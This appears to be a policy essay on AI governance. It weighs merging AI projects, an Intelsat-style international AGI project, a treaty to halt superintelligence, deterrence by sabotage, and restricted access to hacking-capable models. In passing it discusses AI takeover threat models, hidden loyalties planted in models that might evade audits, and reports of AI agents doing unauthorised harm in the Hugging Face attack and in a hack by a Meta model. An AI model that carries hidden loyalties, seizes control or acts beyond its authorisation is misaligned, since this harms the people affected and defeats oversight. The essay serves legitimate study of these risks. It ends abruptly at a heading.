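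Having several projects probably helps most against exclusive access, and least against a leader who openly fills the government with loyal AI. The benefit against hidden loyalties depends on how good the tests are. If one outside laboratory has a 30% chance of finding a hidden loyalty in a model, there is about a 76% chance that at least one of four laboratories testing independently would find it. But the laboratories might all use the same method and miss the same loyalty, and a company that sells access to its model rarely lets rivals examine the weights. More projects also mean more executives who might try to plant a hidden loyalty.

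The report recommends that developers set rules against helping with coups, enforce them even against their own executives, and audit their systems for hidden loyalties. It also recommends that they share their most capable systems with several groups, so that no faction has an advantage the others cannot match. Its recommendations for governments are to set principles for their own use of AI, oversee the leading projects more closely, and buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers.

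Most of these measures could work with one project, but the last could not, because it requires several independent suppliers. This is a strong practical argument against a full merger, particularly for military AI. The report acknowledges that a leader could dismantle many of the safeguards on the way to power. These safeguards are therefore most useful if they reveal the early steps while courts, legislators and soldiers can still act.

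### Arguments for merging

A more basic objection from readers of Hadshar and Davidson's note is that if humanity loses control of AI, it matters much less which humans the projects had empowered. The argument against merging therefore depends on an AI takeover being fairly unlikely. Hadshar and Davidson put the risk of disaster from misaligned AI below 10%, which they say is lower than many people's estimates. They have not modelled the trade-off in detail.

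Suppose merging the projects would cut the risk of an AI takeover by a fifth and add three percentage points to the risk of a permanent human dictatorship. If the two outcomes are equally bad, merging is worthwhile only when the original takeover risk is above 15%. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10% to 20%, which includes that threshold. People who think extinction is worse than dictatorship would accept a merger at a lower takeover risk.

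A high estimate of the risk of AI takeover supports merging the projects only if merging makes a takeover less likely. If a national project made China race harder and left both countries less time for safety, a higher estimate would strengthen the argument against merging. Much of the dispute about loss of control is therefore about how China would respond.

The two risks also overlap. In a discussion of the coups report, one reader argued that an attempted AI-enabled coup would make it easier for misaligned AI to seize power for itself. The plotter would have to trust the AI with weapons and government, and could hardly ask many people to supervise it without revealing the plan. If so, preventing coups would also reduce the risk of an AI takeover, which weakens the objection that concentrated human power is a secondary concern.

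Evidence of dangerous AI behaviour has grown since the note came out. In the original discussion, one author wrote that there was basically no empirical evidence that AI seeks power by default. The Hugging Face attack showed that AI agents can do serious unauthorised harm, though not that they want lasting control. In November 2026 Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned that people might lose control of AI that improves itself. Common Dreams reports that he wanted the whole industry to act very differently, which is not a call for it to merge. These events are some reason to raise the estimate of takeover risk, but they are much weaker evidence about whether a single project would reduce that risk.

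Another argument for having fewer projects is that a single careless one could cause a catastrophe. The author replied that a single careful project might also improve the rest. If a laboratory showed that it could build safe AI at a competitive price, regulators could demand the same of its rivals, who could no longer claim it was impossible. A government that picked one of today's laboratories at random and closed the others might close the careful one.

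The author thought this benefit was larger for now, but that the balance could reverse once AI could design weapons capable of destroying the world. That seems right, because a good example takes time to spread and a catastrophe could happen first. In 2025, after becoming more worried about races, the author wrote that two projects were probably better than one and probably better than six. This position is more useful than a general preference for several projects, and it accepts part of the case for merging.

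Merging might also be good because it would slow AI development. One commenter thought this was the most important consideration, since a large delay would give researchers more time to learn how to control AI. He cited nuclear fusion, where he believed progress had slowed after funding concentrated on one expensive reactor design. Another reader replied that the real obstacle was a lack of suitable materials, so the example is inconclusive. One of the note's authors disliked slowing down through general incompetence, because the bureaucracy that delayed new capabilities could also delay safety work. Deliberately limiting dangerous training would be a better way to gain time.

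### One project for pre-training only

The same discussion produced a compromise meant to end the race without creating an all-powerful company. A single project would do all the pre-training and assess whether the resulting models could cause a global catastrophe. It could do further training only as needed for those two jobs. More than five private companies would then adapt the models, build products with them, test them for particular uses and sell access.

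For example, the project might train a general model and check whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. If it could not, one company could adapt the model for hospitals and another for engineers, and they would compete on price and quality. The project could not charge monopoly prices, advertise or use its profits for lobbying. No company could gain an advantage by rushing to pre-train a larger model, because only the project could do pre-training, the most expensive part of development.

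One weakness is that companies could still race to adapt the models. Much of the recent improvement in AI has come from training done after pre-training, especially reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. If companies could do this training without limit, one might turn an approved model into a dangerous one. If the project had to approve every major change, it would gain much of the control the plan was meant to deny it. Limiting the computing power companies could use for adaptation might work, but a regulator would have to keep lowering the limit as methods improved.

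The division of labour also does little to prevent a coup from inside the project. The project would always have the newest model first, and the plan explicitly lets it build AI research agents. Its leaders could break the rules, adapt the model themselves and use it secretly. They could also plant a hidden loyalty during pre-training, which might survive everything the companies did afterwards and reach all their customers at once. In this respect the plan could be worse than having several projects, where a hidden loyalty in one company's model would not affect the others.

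A law alone would probably not keep the project within its limits, because its leaders might have the government's support or become more powerful than the courts. The project would be easier to restrain if it depended on organisations it did not control. For instance, several cloud companies could own its machines and report how it used them, and Congress could fund it one year at a time. Outside inspectors could compare the machines' records with the training the project had declared. To run many research agents secretly, the project would have to hide the computing power they used from all of these organisations.

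But AI might eventually help the project evade the inspectors, or make it so valuable that Congress would not dare to cut its funding. Hadshar and Davidson suggest requiring the project to share models nearly as good as its best with the companies, so that outsiders would have comparable tools for checking it. If the companies could only use the models on the project's computers, the project could cut them off in a dispute. Giving them copies of the weights would let them keep working without its permission, but would also give thieves more places to steal from. The copies would also become outdated unless the project kept supplying new ones, so even this check would weaken quickly if AI was improving fast.

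## A shared project, a treaty or deterrence between states

If one country builds AGI alone, the rest may be unable to stop it from dominating them. To prevent this, allied governments could jointly own a project. Rivals could instead agree that nobody will build superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than people at all cognitive work. Or each power could threaten to disable any project that would let a rival dominate it. The shared project would recentralise development and the treaty would recentralise authority, while deterrence would leave development and authority with rival governments.

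| | Shared project | Treaty to halt | Deterrence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Member governments, with America holding 52% of votes | America and China, each with a veto | Each power for itself |
| What is forbidden | Very large training runs without the project's approval | Training above a much lower limit, and research towards superintelligence | A bid for dominance, as rivals judge it |
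| How others detect a breach | Oversight of large training runs | Chip tracking, inspections, informants and spying | Mainly spying |
| What follows a breach | Exclusion from AI trade | Sanctions, then disruption of the project | Disruption of the project |
| Main way to abuse it | America seizes the project, or its members dominate outsiders | A veto protects its holder's own breach | A power attacks on a pretext |

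### A project modelled on Intelsat

Intelsat was a consortium that ran the world's main communications satellites. America led in satellite technology in the early 1960s and could have built a network alone or let the telephone company AT&T build one, as Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) recounts. AT&T would probably have served rich countries, where most of the calls were, but the government also wanted to win over poorer countries in its contest with the Soviet Union. In 1962 Congress created a private company, COMSAT, to build a global system with other nations. Two years later the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and several European countries founded Intelsat.

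Members' votes depended on how much they were likely to use the system. America started with 60.1% of the votes, and the rules guaranteed it at least 50.5%, so it could block anything. But 14 kinds of important decision also needed 12.5 percentage points from other members, which meant persuading some Europeans. For some of these decisions, including budgets and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5 points after 60 days of deadlock. Canada, Japan and Australia together held exactly 8.5 points, so if all three sided with America, Europe could delay a launch but not block it. In practice, most decisions were unanimous.

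Permanent rules replaced these interim ones in 1973, capping the American vote at 40% and beginning to move management from COMSAT to Intelsat itself. Intelsat had achieved global coverage in 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing. It later faced competition from domestic and regional satellites and then from fibre-optic cables, and became a private company in 2001.

Forethought sees Intelsat as proof that countries can jointly build a technology with both commercial and strategic value. The founders took only two years to reach an agreement because they kept the group small and left the hardest questions for later. America got control over the early choices, and its allies got technical information and a promise of more influence later. Intelsat also shaped the technology by choosing satellites that stay above one spot on the Earth, whose simpler ground stations suited poorer countries.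 A joint AGI project could similarly favour safer uses of AI.

The comparison is weaker for military uses. Armed forces built their own classified satellites, so Intelsat did not have to share their secrets, but an AGI system could do both civilian and military work. A country that left Intelsat also could not have used its satellites to conquer the others. But America depends on its allies more for AI than it did for satellites, because it needs Dutch machines to make the most advanced chips. This gives those allies more bargaining power than Intelsat's European members had.

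### How an Intelsat for AGI would work

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) bases a draft treaty on the analogy, but warns that many of the details are probably wrong. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Other countries, including China, could join later. The founders would leave out Taiwan at first to make it easier for China to join.

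America would hold 52% of the shares and the other eight founders 15% between them. Another 10% would go to countries that followed basic rules, and the remaining 23% would be for sale to later members, including companies, which would get no vote. America could take most decisions alone and block any decision. Major decisions, such as releasing a model or changing the goals its developers train it to follow, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

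The requirement for founders' agreement could be the only effective check on America. If companies bought the whole 23% and only voting shares counted, America would have 52 votes out of 77, or 67.5%, and would pass the two-thirds test alone. It would then need the agreement of only five other founders. But this requirement appears only in the summary of the proposal, not in the draft treaty text. Unless negotiators add it to the treaty, the biggest decisions might need no allied support.

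Countries could not use more than 10²⁷ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic calculations a computer performs, to train a model without the project's permission. Members would also accept checks that their models could not do much to automate AI research. The draft has little detail on how anyone would find a secret training run. The project would hire one or more companies to build AGI and pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than would otherwise happen. Forethought accepts that this would bring AGI sooner, because it hopes the project would gain a large enough lead to pause when necessary.

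Countries that broke the rules would lose access to AI-related trade. Those that kept them would get cheap access to some models, a share of the profits and a promise that nobody would use AI to violate their sovereignty. These terms are a strong incentive for a country that has to import its chips, but a weaker one for China, which is building its own chip industry. If China stayed out, the threat of exclusion might also push it to build faster, as a single American project might.

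The most obvious abuse would be for America to seize the project once it had AGI. To prevent this, the project would put half its data centres in other founding countries and give every founder a kill switch to shut the machines down. It would also encrypt the model weights and divide them among the founders, so that two-thirds of the founders would have to agree before the weights could be used.

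These safeguards protect well against theft of stored weights, but less well against the country hosting a running model. Chips normally have to decrypt the weights to use them, so whoever controls the building might copy them then. Like Buterin's emergency brake, the kill switches could let any one holder stop everything for a bad reason. With nine founders instead of three bodies, the same 1% yearly chance for each would make a wrongful shutdown about 9% likely each year.

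### Could an AGI developer become a world government?

Forethought wants several governments in charge partly because the first AGI developer might end up ruling everyone. Its *AGI and World Government* (2026) supposes that the AGI does what the developer's governing board wants and quickly leads to superintelligence. The developer might then automate nearly all the economy, build an army, disarm other powers without bloodshed and stop anyone from building a rival system. It could still give power away, for example by publishing its models, but nobody could force it to. Its board would in effect be a world government, even if nobody had meant to create one.

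How likely this is depends on how fast AI improves, how long rapid progress lasts and whether the developer still needs outsiders. A developer that needs foreign chips has to bargain with the countries that supply them. Cotra's argument about a company pulling ahead rests on a similar assumption about acceleration, and nobody yet knows whether that assumption will hold.

Forethought thinks a private company is the least likely developer to become a world government, because its own government can watch it and take it over by force. A government project has no higher authority at home, though foreign powers could threaten war or withhold chipmaking equipment. A coalition that included the main chipmaking countries would be harder to threaten. With no higher authority and less exposure to foreign pressure, the shared project would have to rely on its members to check each other.

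Forethought still prefers the coalition, because company boards are not designed to hold political power and a chief executive might train the AGI to be loyal to them personally. It also expects the government to take over a successful company anyway, probably in a hurry and without consulting allies. If one member of a coalition became authoritarian, the others could resist. That seems right while the others can shut the project down or withhold something it needs, but much less so once America can run it without them.

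Forethought's argument for limiting formal power to a coalition of democracies is only partly convincing. America would probably refuse to join a global democracy, so insisting on one might lead to no shared project at all. Forethought also says that moving from one ruler to 100 million represented people is a gain of eight orders of magnitude, while moving from hundreds of millions to 8 billion adds only about one more. That may be a reasonable way to measure diversity of moral views, but it is a poor measure of legitimacy because the last order of magnitude contains most of humanity.

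Forethought also cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people said rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern their country. In the countries most likely to join the project, the figure was 31%. This is some evidence that a wider electorate might choose a more authoritarian project, though people's views on national government may not apply to a world body.

Forethought would make the first arrangements temporary, as Intelsat did. Its draft treaty requires permanent ones within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. But America accepted a smaller share of Intelsat partly because it expected its technical lead to shrink. If the argument about world government is correct, an AGI project could become impossible to challenge well before the five-year deadline, and whoever controlled it would have little reason to give up power. It would be safer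 to start renegotiating when AI reaches some lower level of capability, while every founder still has something to withhold.

### A treaty to halt superintelligence

A shared project would still build superintelligence, which would be a mistake if nobody knows how to control it. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) instead drafted a treaty to stop anyone from building it until researchers have a strong record of solving alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the goals people intend. That might take decades. The team works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose leaders argue that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would cause human extinction.

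The halt would have to be global. The drafters estimate that if America stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only America and China stopped, the next competitor might take a couple of years.

An Executive Council, initially just America and China, would govern the treaty by consensus. A technical body would do the everyday work, and either country could veto its decisions. The body's director could change the limits immediately if delay would endanger security, but a change would lapse after 30 days without the council's approval. This arrangement gives the two leading AI powers a reason to join, but it also lets two governments, one of them not a democracy, decide for everyone else.

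The treaty would restrict training according to how much computing it uses:

| Training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must approve it on site |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine |
| Further training of models that already exist | Banned above 10²³ FLOP |

The main limit on training compute is a thousand times lower than the one for an Intelsat for AGI. It is also lower than what developers had already used by 2025. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model, took about four times as much compute as the limit allows. People could keep using existing models. The drafters chose a low limit because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it.

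They would also ban research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, because better methods have cut the computing needed for a given capability by a factor of about three each year. Sixteen Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip, would currently take about two years to perform 10²⁴ FLOP. After four more years of such improvement, the same chips could train an equally capable model in about nine days. If this continued, inspectors would eventually have to monitor ordinary computers.

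This is a good argument that a limit on computing would not last by itself, but the research ban may be the hardest part to enforce in a free country. The drafters point to the American Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made some nuclear information secret from the moment anyone created it. The courts have never settled whether that is constitutional, because the government dropped the 1979 case that might have tested it. An idea for a better algorithm is also much easier to hide than a uranium plant.

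### Enforcing and abusing the treaty

Governments would have 120 days to put every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) into declared buildings. Owners could keep their large data centres, and people with smaller clusters could use their chips remotely after moving them. Monitors would track new chips from the factory. Inspectors could also limit how quickly chips exchange data. Training currently needs much faster connections than running a finished model, so people could keep using old models but not train new ones.

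Scher and colleagues expect intelligence services to be able to find data centres with as few as 10,000 H100 chips, partly from their size and electricity use. They are unsure whether a thousand chips could be found, and think finding fewer than a hundred may be quite difficult. To catch smaller projects, they propose interviewing researchers, protecting informants and offering informants asylum. They estimate that the leading AI companies have around 5,000 technical researchers, so watching most of them might be feasible, though intrusive.

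Countries could also request surprise inspections of suspected sites, with access within 24 hours. But each inspection would need the council's consensus, so America or China could block an inspection of its own site. Either could also reject individual inspectors. The two countries' spies would still be watching, and a refusal would look suspicious, but the formal procedure would be weakest against the two countries most able to build superintelligence. In 1946, Baruch wanted to abolish the veto to avoid a similar problem.

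Governments would first respond to a breach of the treaty with diplomacy and economic sanctions. If those failed, they could disrupt the offending project, which would be easier if they knew where the chips were. The treaty would therefore rely partly on the same threat as deterrence, but it would add shared evidence and a process for settling disputes before anyone acted.

The drafters admit that a country could break out of the treaty quickly if it kept its chips. Destroying existing chips and the factories that make them might give others a decade or more to respond, but would also end most useful AI. They prefer to keep the chips and monitor them. The case for keeping them was more convincing in August 2025, when the drafters thought it was not obvious that existing models could do enough AI research to bring superintelligence much closer. Once a model can do such research, preventing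 new training is not enough, and monitors also have to check what people ask existing models to do.

A government could abuse its powers under the treaty to watch critics or favour certain companies. Scher and colleagues reply that continuing on the current course carries a far greater authoritarian risk, because one to ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence. They suggest limiting each authority's powers narrowly and making its work transparent. Their reply is strong if superintelligence is close, but if it is decades away, governments would be accepting surveillance now to prevent a danger that narrower rules might have time to address. The restrictions could also be hard to lift, since either America or China could block any change.

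### Deterrence by sabotage

Deterrence needs neither a treaty nor a shared institution. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes it under the name Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote the paper with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang.

A country that builds a superintelligence could lose control of it, which would endanger everyone, or keep control and dominate its rivals. Either way, a rival has a strong reason to disable the project before it succeeds. A government that expects this has less reason to start, so each side holds back. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang apply this reasoning to an American Manhattan Project for superintelligence, which they expect would typically lead to extreme escalation. They see their deterrence doctrine partly as a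 prediction of what rival powers will do anyway.

In nuclear deterrence, states threaten to retaliate after an attack, which everyone can usually see. Under MAIM, a government would have to act against something that had not happened yet, relying on secret intelligence about what a computer system might soon be able to do.

A government would have to know what its rivals were building. Large data centres are hard to hide, but they look much the same whether their chips are used to answer customers' questions or to automate AI research. Suppose a country has ten large projects and only one is a bid for dominance. A rival's spies have an 80% chance of flagging that one and a 10% chance of wrongly flagging each of the others. On average, they would flag 0.8 dangerous projects and 0.9 harmless ones, so more than half their warnings would be false. Better spying would help, but it might also look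 like preparation for an attack.

Deterrence also requires both sides to have a similar idea of what would provoke a response. *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends agreeing in advance which projects are destabilising and which are acceptable. That would help, but governments would still face the uncertainty that led MIRI's researchers to set a low training limit. A government that acts early may attack a harmless project, while one that waits for clear evidence may find its rival already too strong to stop. A vague threshold can still deter, as it sometimes does with nuclear weapons, but a rival that improves its AI gradually may never reach a point where attacking it seems worthwhile.

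**Escalation.** The attacked country might retaliate. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if developers made their projects very resistant to cyberattack and sabotage, rivals could threaten them only with a missile strike, and that this situation would be dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and his co-authors recommend making the steps of escalation clear beforehand and building data centres away from cities. Remote sites would reduce civilian deaths, but striking one would still be an attack on another country's territory and might kill people there.

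Deterrence is probably also temporary. *Against racing to AGI* considers it implausible that such threats would halt AI permanently, though they might slow the most advanced projects for a while. It still favours considering deterrence if there is substantial evidence that a catastrophe or a rival's bid for dominance is close. Deterrence is easier to defend as an emergency measure of this kind than as the normal way to govern AI. The delay would be most valuable if governments used it to negotiate, but each side might instead use it to hide and harden its projects.

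A powerful government could abuse the doctrine of deterrence by calling a competitor's ordinary AI industry a bid for dominance. Weaker countries could not make the same threat, so they would have little protection from the powers that could. Deterrence also would not protect people from their own government, because two powers could deter each other while each used AI to control its citizens.

### Where US–China diplomacy stands

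American and Chinese officials first held high-level talks on AI dangers in California in 2023. The Los Angeles Times article *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reports that the next round, in Switzerland in 2024, went badly. The Chinese delegation treated American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and soon turned to American limits on technology exports. That November, the two countries did agree to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

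The Trump administration showed little interest in continuing the talks until 2026, when the ability of Anthropic's Mythos model to break into computers alarmed both governments. At a summit in Beijing in May, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to start a government dialogue on AI, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said one aim was to keep such models away from non-state actors. The two powers can share this goal more easily than limits on governments, because neither has to give up its own best systems.

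At their Washington summit in September, Trump and Xi established a dialogue on AI, which the White House calls the US–China Super Intelligence Dialogue. The White House promised another exchange by November and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to a fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026).

The incident channel could make deterrence less dangerous. If an AI agent broke into a Chinese hospital's computers without orders, American officials could warn Beijing before it assumed the break-in was deliberate. But the technology-policy specialist Paul Triolo explains in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and then agree with the other on which ones to pass on. A warning would also work only if the other side believed it, and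 a government that had ordered an attack could use the channel to claim it was an accident.

Bessent said in November that the two countries also expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). That would be a modest step towards the treaty. MIRI's researchers want governments to begin with transparency and confidence-building measures, and move to a full halt only later.

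Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. In Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Bessent says they agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. This goes further than the 2024 nuclear agreement, but "major" could be interpreted in many ways. In the Chinese account, which was more general, Xi called for AI to remain under human control. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports a promise of more cooperation on AI but no major breakthrough.

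Neither Trump nor Xi has publicly offered to limit training. After the September summit, Trump said America was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He claimed a lead of at least a year and said he did not want to share it. China's foreign ministry said it wants the United Nations to have a central role in governing AI, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. A central UN role fits poorly with both Forethought's coalition of democracies and a two-country council.

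Each government also suspects the other of using talk of safety to hold it back. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap. Trump said in September that the Chinese wanted to stop American progress because America was ahead. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that two Chinese ministries objected. Chris McGuire, a former American security official, said on a panel reported by VOA that the September agreements might already be close to the most the relationship could support. The leaders expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

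## Open weights or restricted access to models that can attack computers

A model that can find a flaw in a program can help someone either fix the flaw or exploit it. By 2026 AI companies had models good enough at finding flaws to alarm governments. Anthropic and OpenAI let only approved users access their models' strongest hacking abilities, which is recentralisation by private companies. Moonshot, a Chinese company, and Meta published the weights of some of their models, which is closer to the diffusion Naam recommends.

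### Who got access to Mythos and Astra

In April 2026 Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview to a group of defenders instead of selling it to everyone. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* names eleven outside launch partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. Over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits. The listed price was $25 per million input tokens (short pieces of text) and $125 per million output tokens.

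In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), a successful attack on any of these organisations' software could be catastrophic, and for most of them it could affect more than 100 million people. Anthropic chose the partners and set the security standards they had to meet. Neither announcement mentions a way for organisations that Anthropic rejected or overlooked to appeal.

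Anthropic also wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and developers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. Its roughly 200 partners are at most about one in a thousand of these. The programme reaches further than that ratio suggests, because when Microsoft or the Linux Foundation fixes a flaw, the fix protects many people who never use Mythos. But the programme doesn't help a hospital whose weak point is a program its own staff wrote.

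OpenAI took a similar approach to GPT-6 Astra in September. Fortune (2026) reported that the first testers of Astra's full cyber abilities included the US government and companies that protect critical infrastructure, but OpenAI would not name the companies. Other customers got Astra with standard safeguards, which make it refuse more cyber work. OpenAI's Daybreak programme for approved defenders has two levels.

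| Level | Who can apply | How Astra treats cyber requests |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | No application needed | Standard safeguards |
| Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations doing defensive work | Standard safeguards, though some weaker models refuse less |
| Daybreak Red | Businesses and other organisations only | Fewer refusals, for work such as authorised break-in tests |

OpenAI decides who qualifies. It considers the applicant's identity, the risks, the intended use and how much the applicant could strengthen cybersecurity more widely. It warns customers that a contract cannot guarantee approval. In September OpenAI said that Daybreak Blue users would later get access to Astra's advanced cyber functions, but they were still waiting in late November.

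Rejected applicants have little recourse. Some can try identity verification again, but OpenAI tells those who remain ineligible that its support staff cannot override the decision or describe the checks behind it. Daybreak is unavailable in some regions. OpenAI admits that it removed some individual Blue users because of a fault in its verification process. It apologised and invited them to reapply, without guaranteeing that they would regain access. One user in *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026), a thread on OpenAI's forum, describes having access for more than a month, losing it through the fault and then failing the new check.

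A government can also override the company's choices. The US government issued an export-control directive that suspended all access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* records that the company later restored access to Mythos 5 for "a set of US organizations" with the government's approval. An electricity company outside the US that relied on such a model would depend on both the developer and the US government for access, with no vote over either.

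### The July letter

Chinese open-weight models helped make the argument over access urgent in Washington. *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (Nolan, 2026) describes models from DeepSeek and Moonshot, which published Kimi K3, as getting uncomfortably close to the leading American models. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the United States might ban Chinese models and that some technology companies opposed a ban.

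On 24 July some of those companies published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. Nvidia's copy (2026) has 25 signatories, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Palantir and Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 signatories by 2 August and said that Microsoft had shepherded the letter. Microsoft's later copy (2026) adds Amazon, Google, OpenAI and SpaceX, but does not include Anthropic.

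The signatories argue that open weights lower prices and let customers keep control of their data. They also argue that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use, and that relying on a few closed models creates "single points of failure". They concede that a developer loses control of weights once it publishes them, and that modified versions are hard to trace. They want governments to avoid "premature restrictions" and to give start-ups and researchers more access to computing. They also defend distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs.

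Signing the letter was easy because it does not commit anyone to publishing a model. OpenAI and Google signed it and still keep their best models closed. Eight of Glasswing's eleven outside launch partners, or their parent companies, also signed, so the supporters of restricted access and of open weights overlap. A company can, without contradiction, want restrictions on the newest model and open release for weaker ones.

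### Zuckerberg's argument from the balance of power

On 10 August Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published an essay called *The Future is for Everyone*. He argues that concentrated control of superintelligence is the main danger, and that everyone should have it so that people and institutions check each other. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, he writes, that person would win even when they were in the wrong, but if everyone had one, the courts would be fairer than they are now. Similarly, he argues that a single holder of superintelligent hacking ability could break into almost anything, but that if everyone had it, people would secure every system.

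The comparison with lawyers is weak because giving everyone the same model doesn't protect everyone equally. In court, both sides know about the case, both have time to prepare and a judge decides between them. A hacker chooses the victim and the moment, and needs only one unprotected way in. The victim may have an equally good model but lack the staff to use it, or may own equipment that the manufacturer no longer updates.

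Zuckerberg partly allows for this. He proposes that leading laboratories give the government unfinished versions of new models, along with engineers, so that it can secure critical systems early. The government would be the first user during a short period of restricted access. But he opposes delaying public release and warns that America could lose its lead if it waits even a month. He also supports export controls on chips, so the balance he wants does not include China.

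On the same day, Meta published Muse Glimmer, which can run on a personal computer with one graphics card. SiliconANGLE reports that, in Meta's own tests, Glimmer beat two open models of similar size on half of about two dozen benchmarks. Meta trained it by distillation from Muse Spark, a larger model. Meta had kept Muse Spark's weights private because of safety concerns, according to eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against 'Closed' AI*, but has since promised to publish a version of Muse Spark 1.2. Publishing Glimmer is weak evidence of whether Meta would publish a model that could hack as well as Mythos.

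Zuckerberg also gave Meta's independent directors the power to approve the safety criteria for releasing models. This check on him is useful but limited, because he controls the company and could probably replace directors who resisted him. Chan and Ortutay (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*, report that his essay appeared days after one of Meta's models hacked another company.

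### Who profits from each policy

All the main parties have a commercial interest in what they recommend.

| Organisation | Position | What it could gain |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Restricts Mythos and did not sign the letter | Revenue from Mythos and its security products |
| OpenAI | Restricts Astra's cyber functions but signed | Cyber-defence sales, which it considers a critical source of revenue |
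| Meta | Publishes some weights and signed | A way to stand out while its closed models trail its rivals' |
| Nvidia | Promoted the letter | Chip sales to everyone who runs their own models |
| Hugging Face | Signed the letter | More models and users on its site |

Critics have attacked both sides on these grounds. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* compares Anthropic's launch to OpenAI's 2019 launch of GPT-2, a much weaker model that OpenAI initially withheld while publicising its fears about it. The Week's *Meta* quotes the Bloomberg columnist Dave Lee, who says Meta lacks an all-powerful closed model only because it "failed to build a competitive one".

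These interests are a good reason to distrust each company's figures, but they don't show which side is right. Anthropic would profit from exclusivity whether or not Mythos was dangerous, and Nvidia from open weights whether or not they made anyone safer. But much of the evidence comes from the same companies.

### How much time a delay buys

Restricted access is supposed to give defenders a head start, which ends when attackers get a comparable model elsewhere. In June 2026 Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of Mythos's class within 6 to 12 months (December 2026 to June 2027), and warned that they might release them without adequate safeguards. Anthropic has an interest in this forecast, which covers closed models as well as open ones. But the forecast does not look too pessimistic so far, since by September OpenAI also had a model whose cyber abilities it wanted to restrict.

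Estimates of the gap between open and closed models depend heavily on the method. Epoch AI put the gap at about a year in late 2024. A year later, using an index that combines many benchmarks, it put the gap at about three months on average. Both estimates are now old, and neither measured hacking specifically. Benchmark comparisons can make the gap look too small if developers have trained their models for the tests. They can also understate it by counting from release dates, since a laboratory that uses a model privately for three months before selling it is three months further ahead than those dates suggest.

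The value of the head start also depends on how quickly defenders fix the flaws they find. Anthropic said that Glasswing's partners had found more than 10,000 severe flaws by June, and that the bottleneck was now checking, reporting and fixing them. If defenders fix a constant share *r* of the remaining flaws each month, the share still open after *t* months is (1 − *r*)ᵗ.

| Share fixed each month | Open after 3 months | Open after 6 months | Open after 12 months |
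|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 86% | 74% | 54% |
| 20% | 51% | 26% | 7% |
| 40% | 22% | 5% | 0.2% |

The rates are invented, but they show why patching speed can matter more than the length of the delay. Six months at 20% leaves far fewer flaws open than a year at 5%. However, an attacker may need only one flaw, and about 2,600 of the original 10,000 would still be open after six months at 20%.

Defenders could be worse off than the formula implies. Publishing a fix can show attackers where the flaw was, so anyone who installs it late may be in more danger for a while. Some old equipment never gets a fix. The next model may also find flaws that Mythos missed, and defenders would then need another head start. A delay therefore helps most when someone is paying for repairs as well as searches. Anthropic's $4 million in donations to open-source security groups is far less than its $100 million in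 credits for using the model. OpenAI has offered local governments, community banks, open-source maintainers and others $1 billion in subsidised Daybreak access over six months, but this too is mainly access to models.

### What happened at Hugging Face

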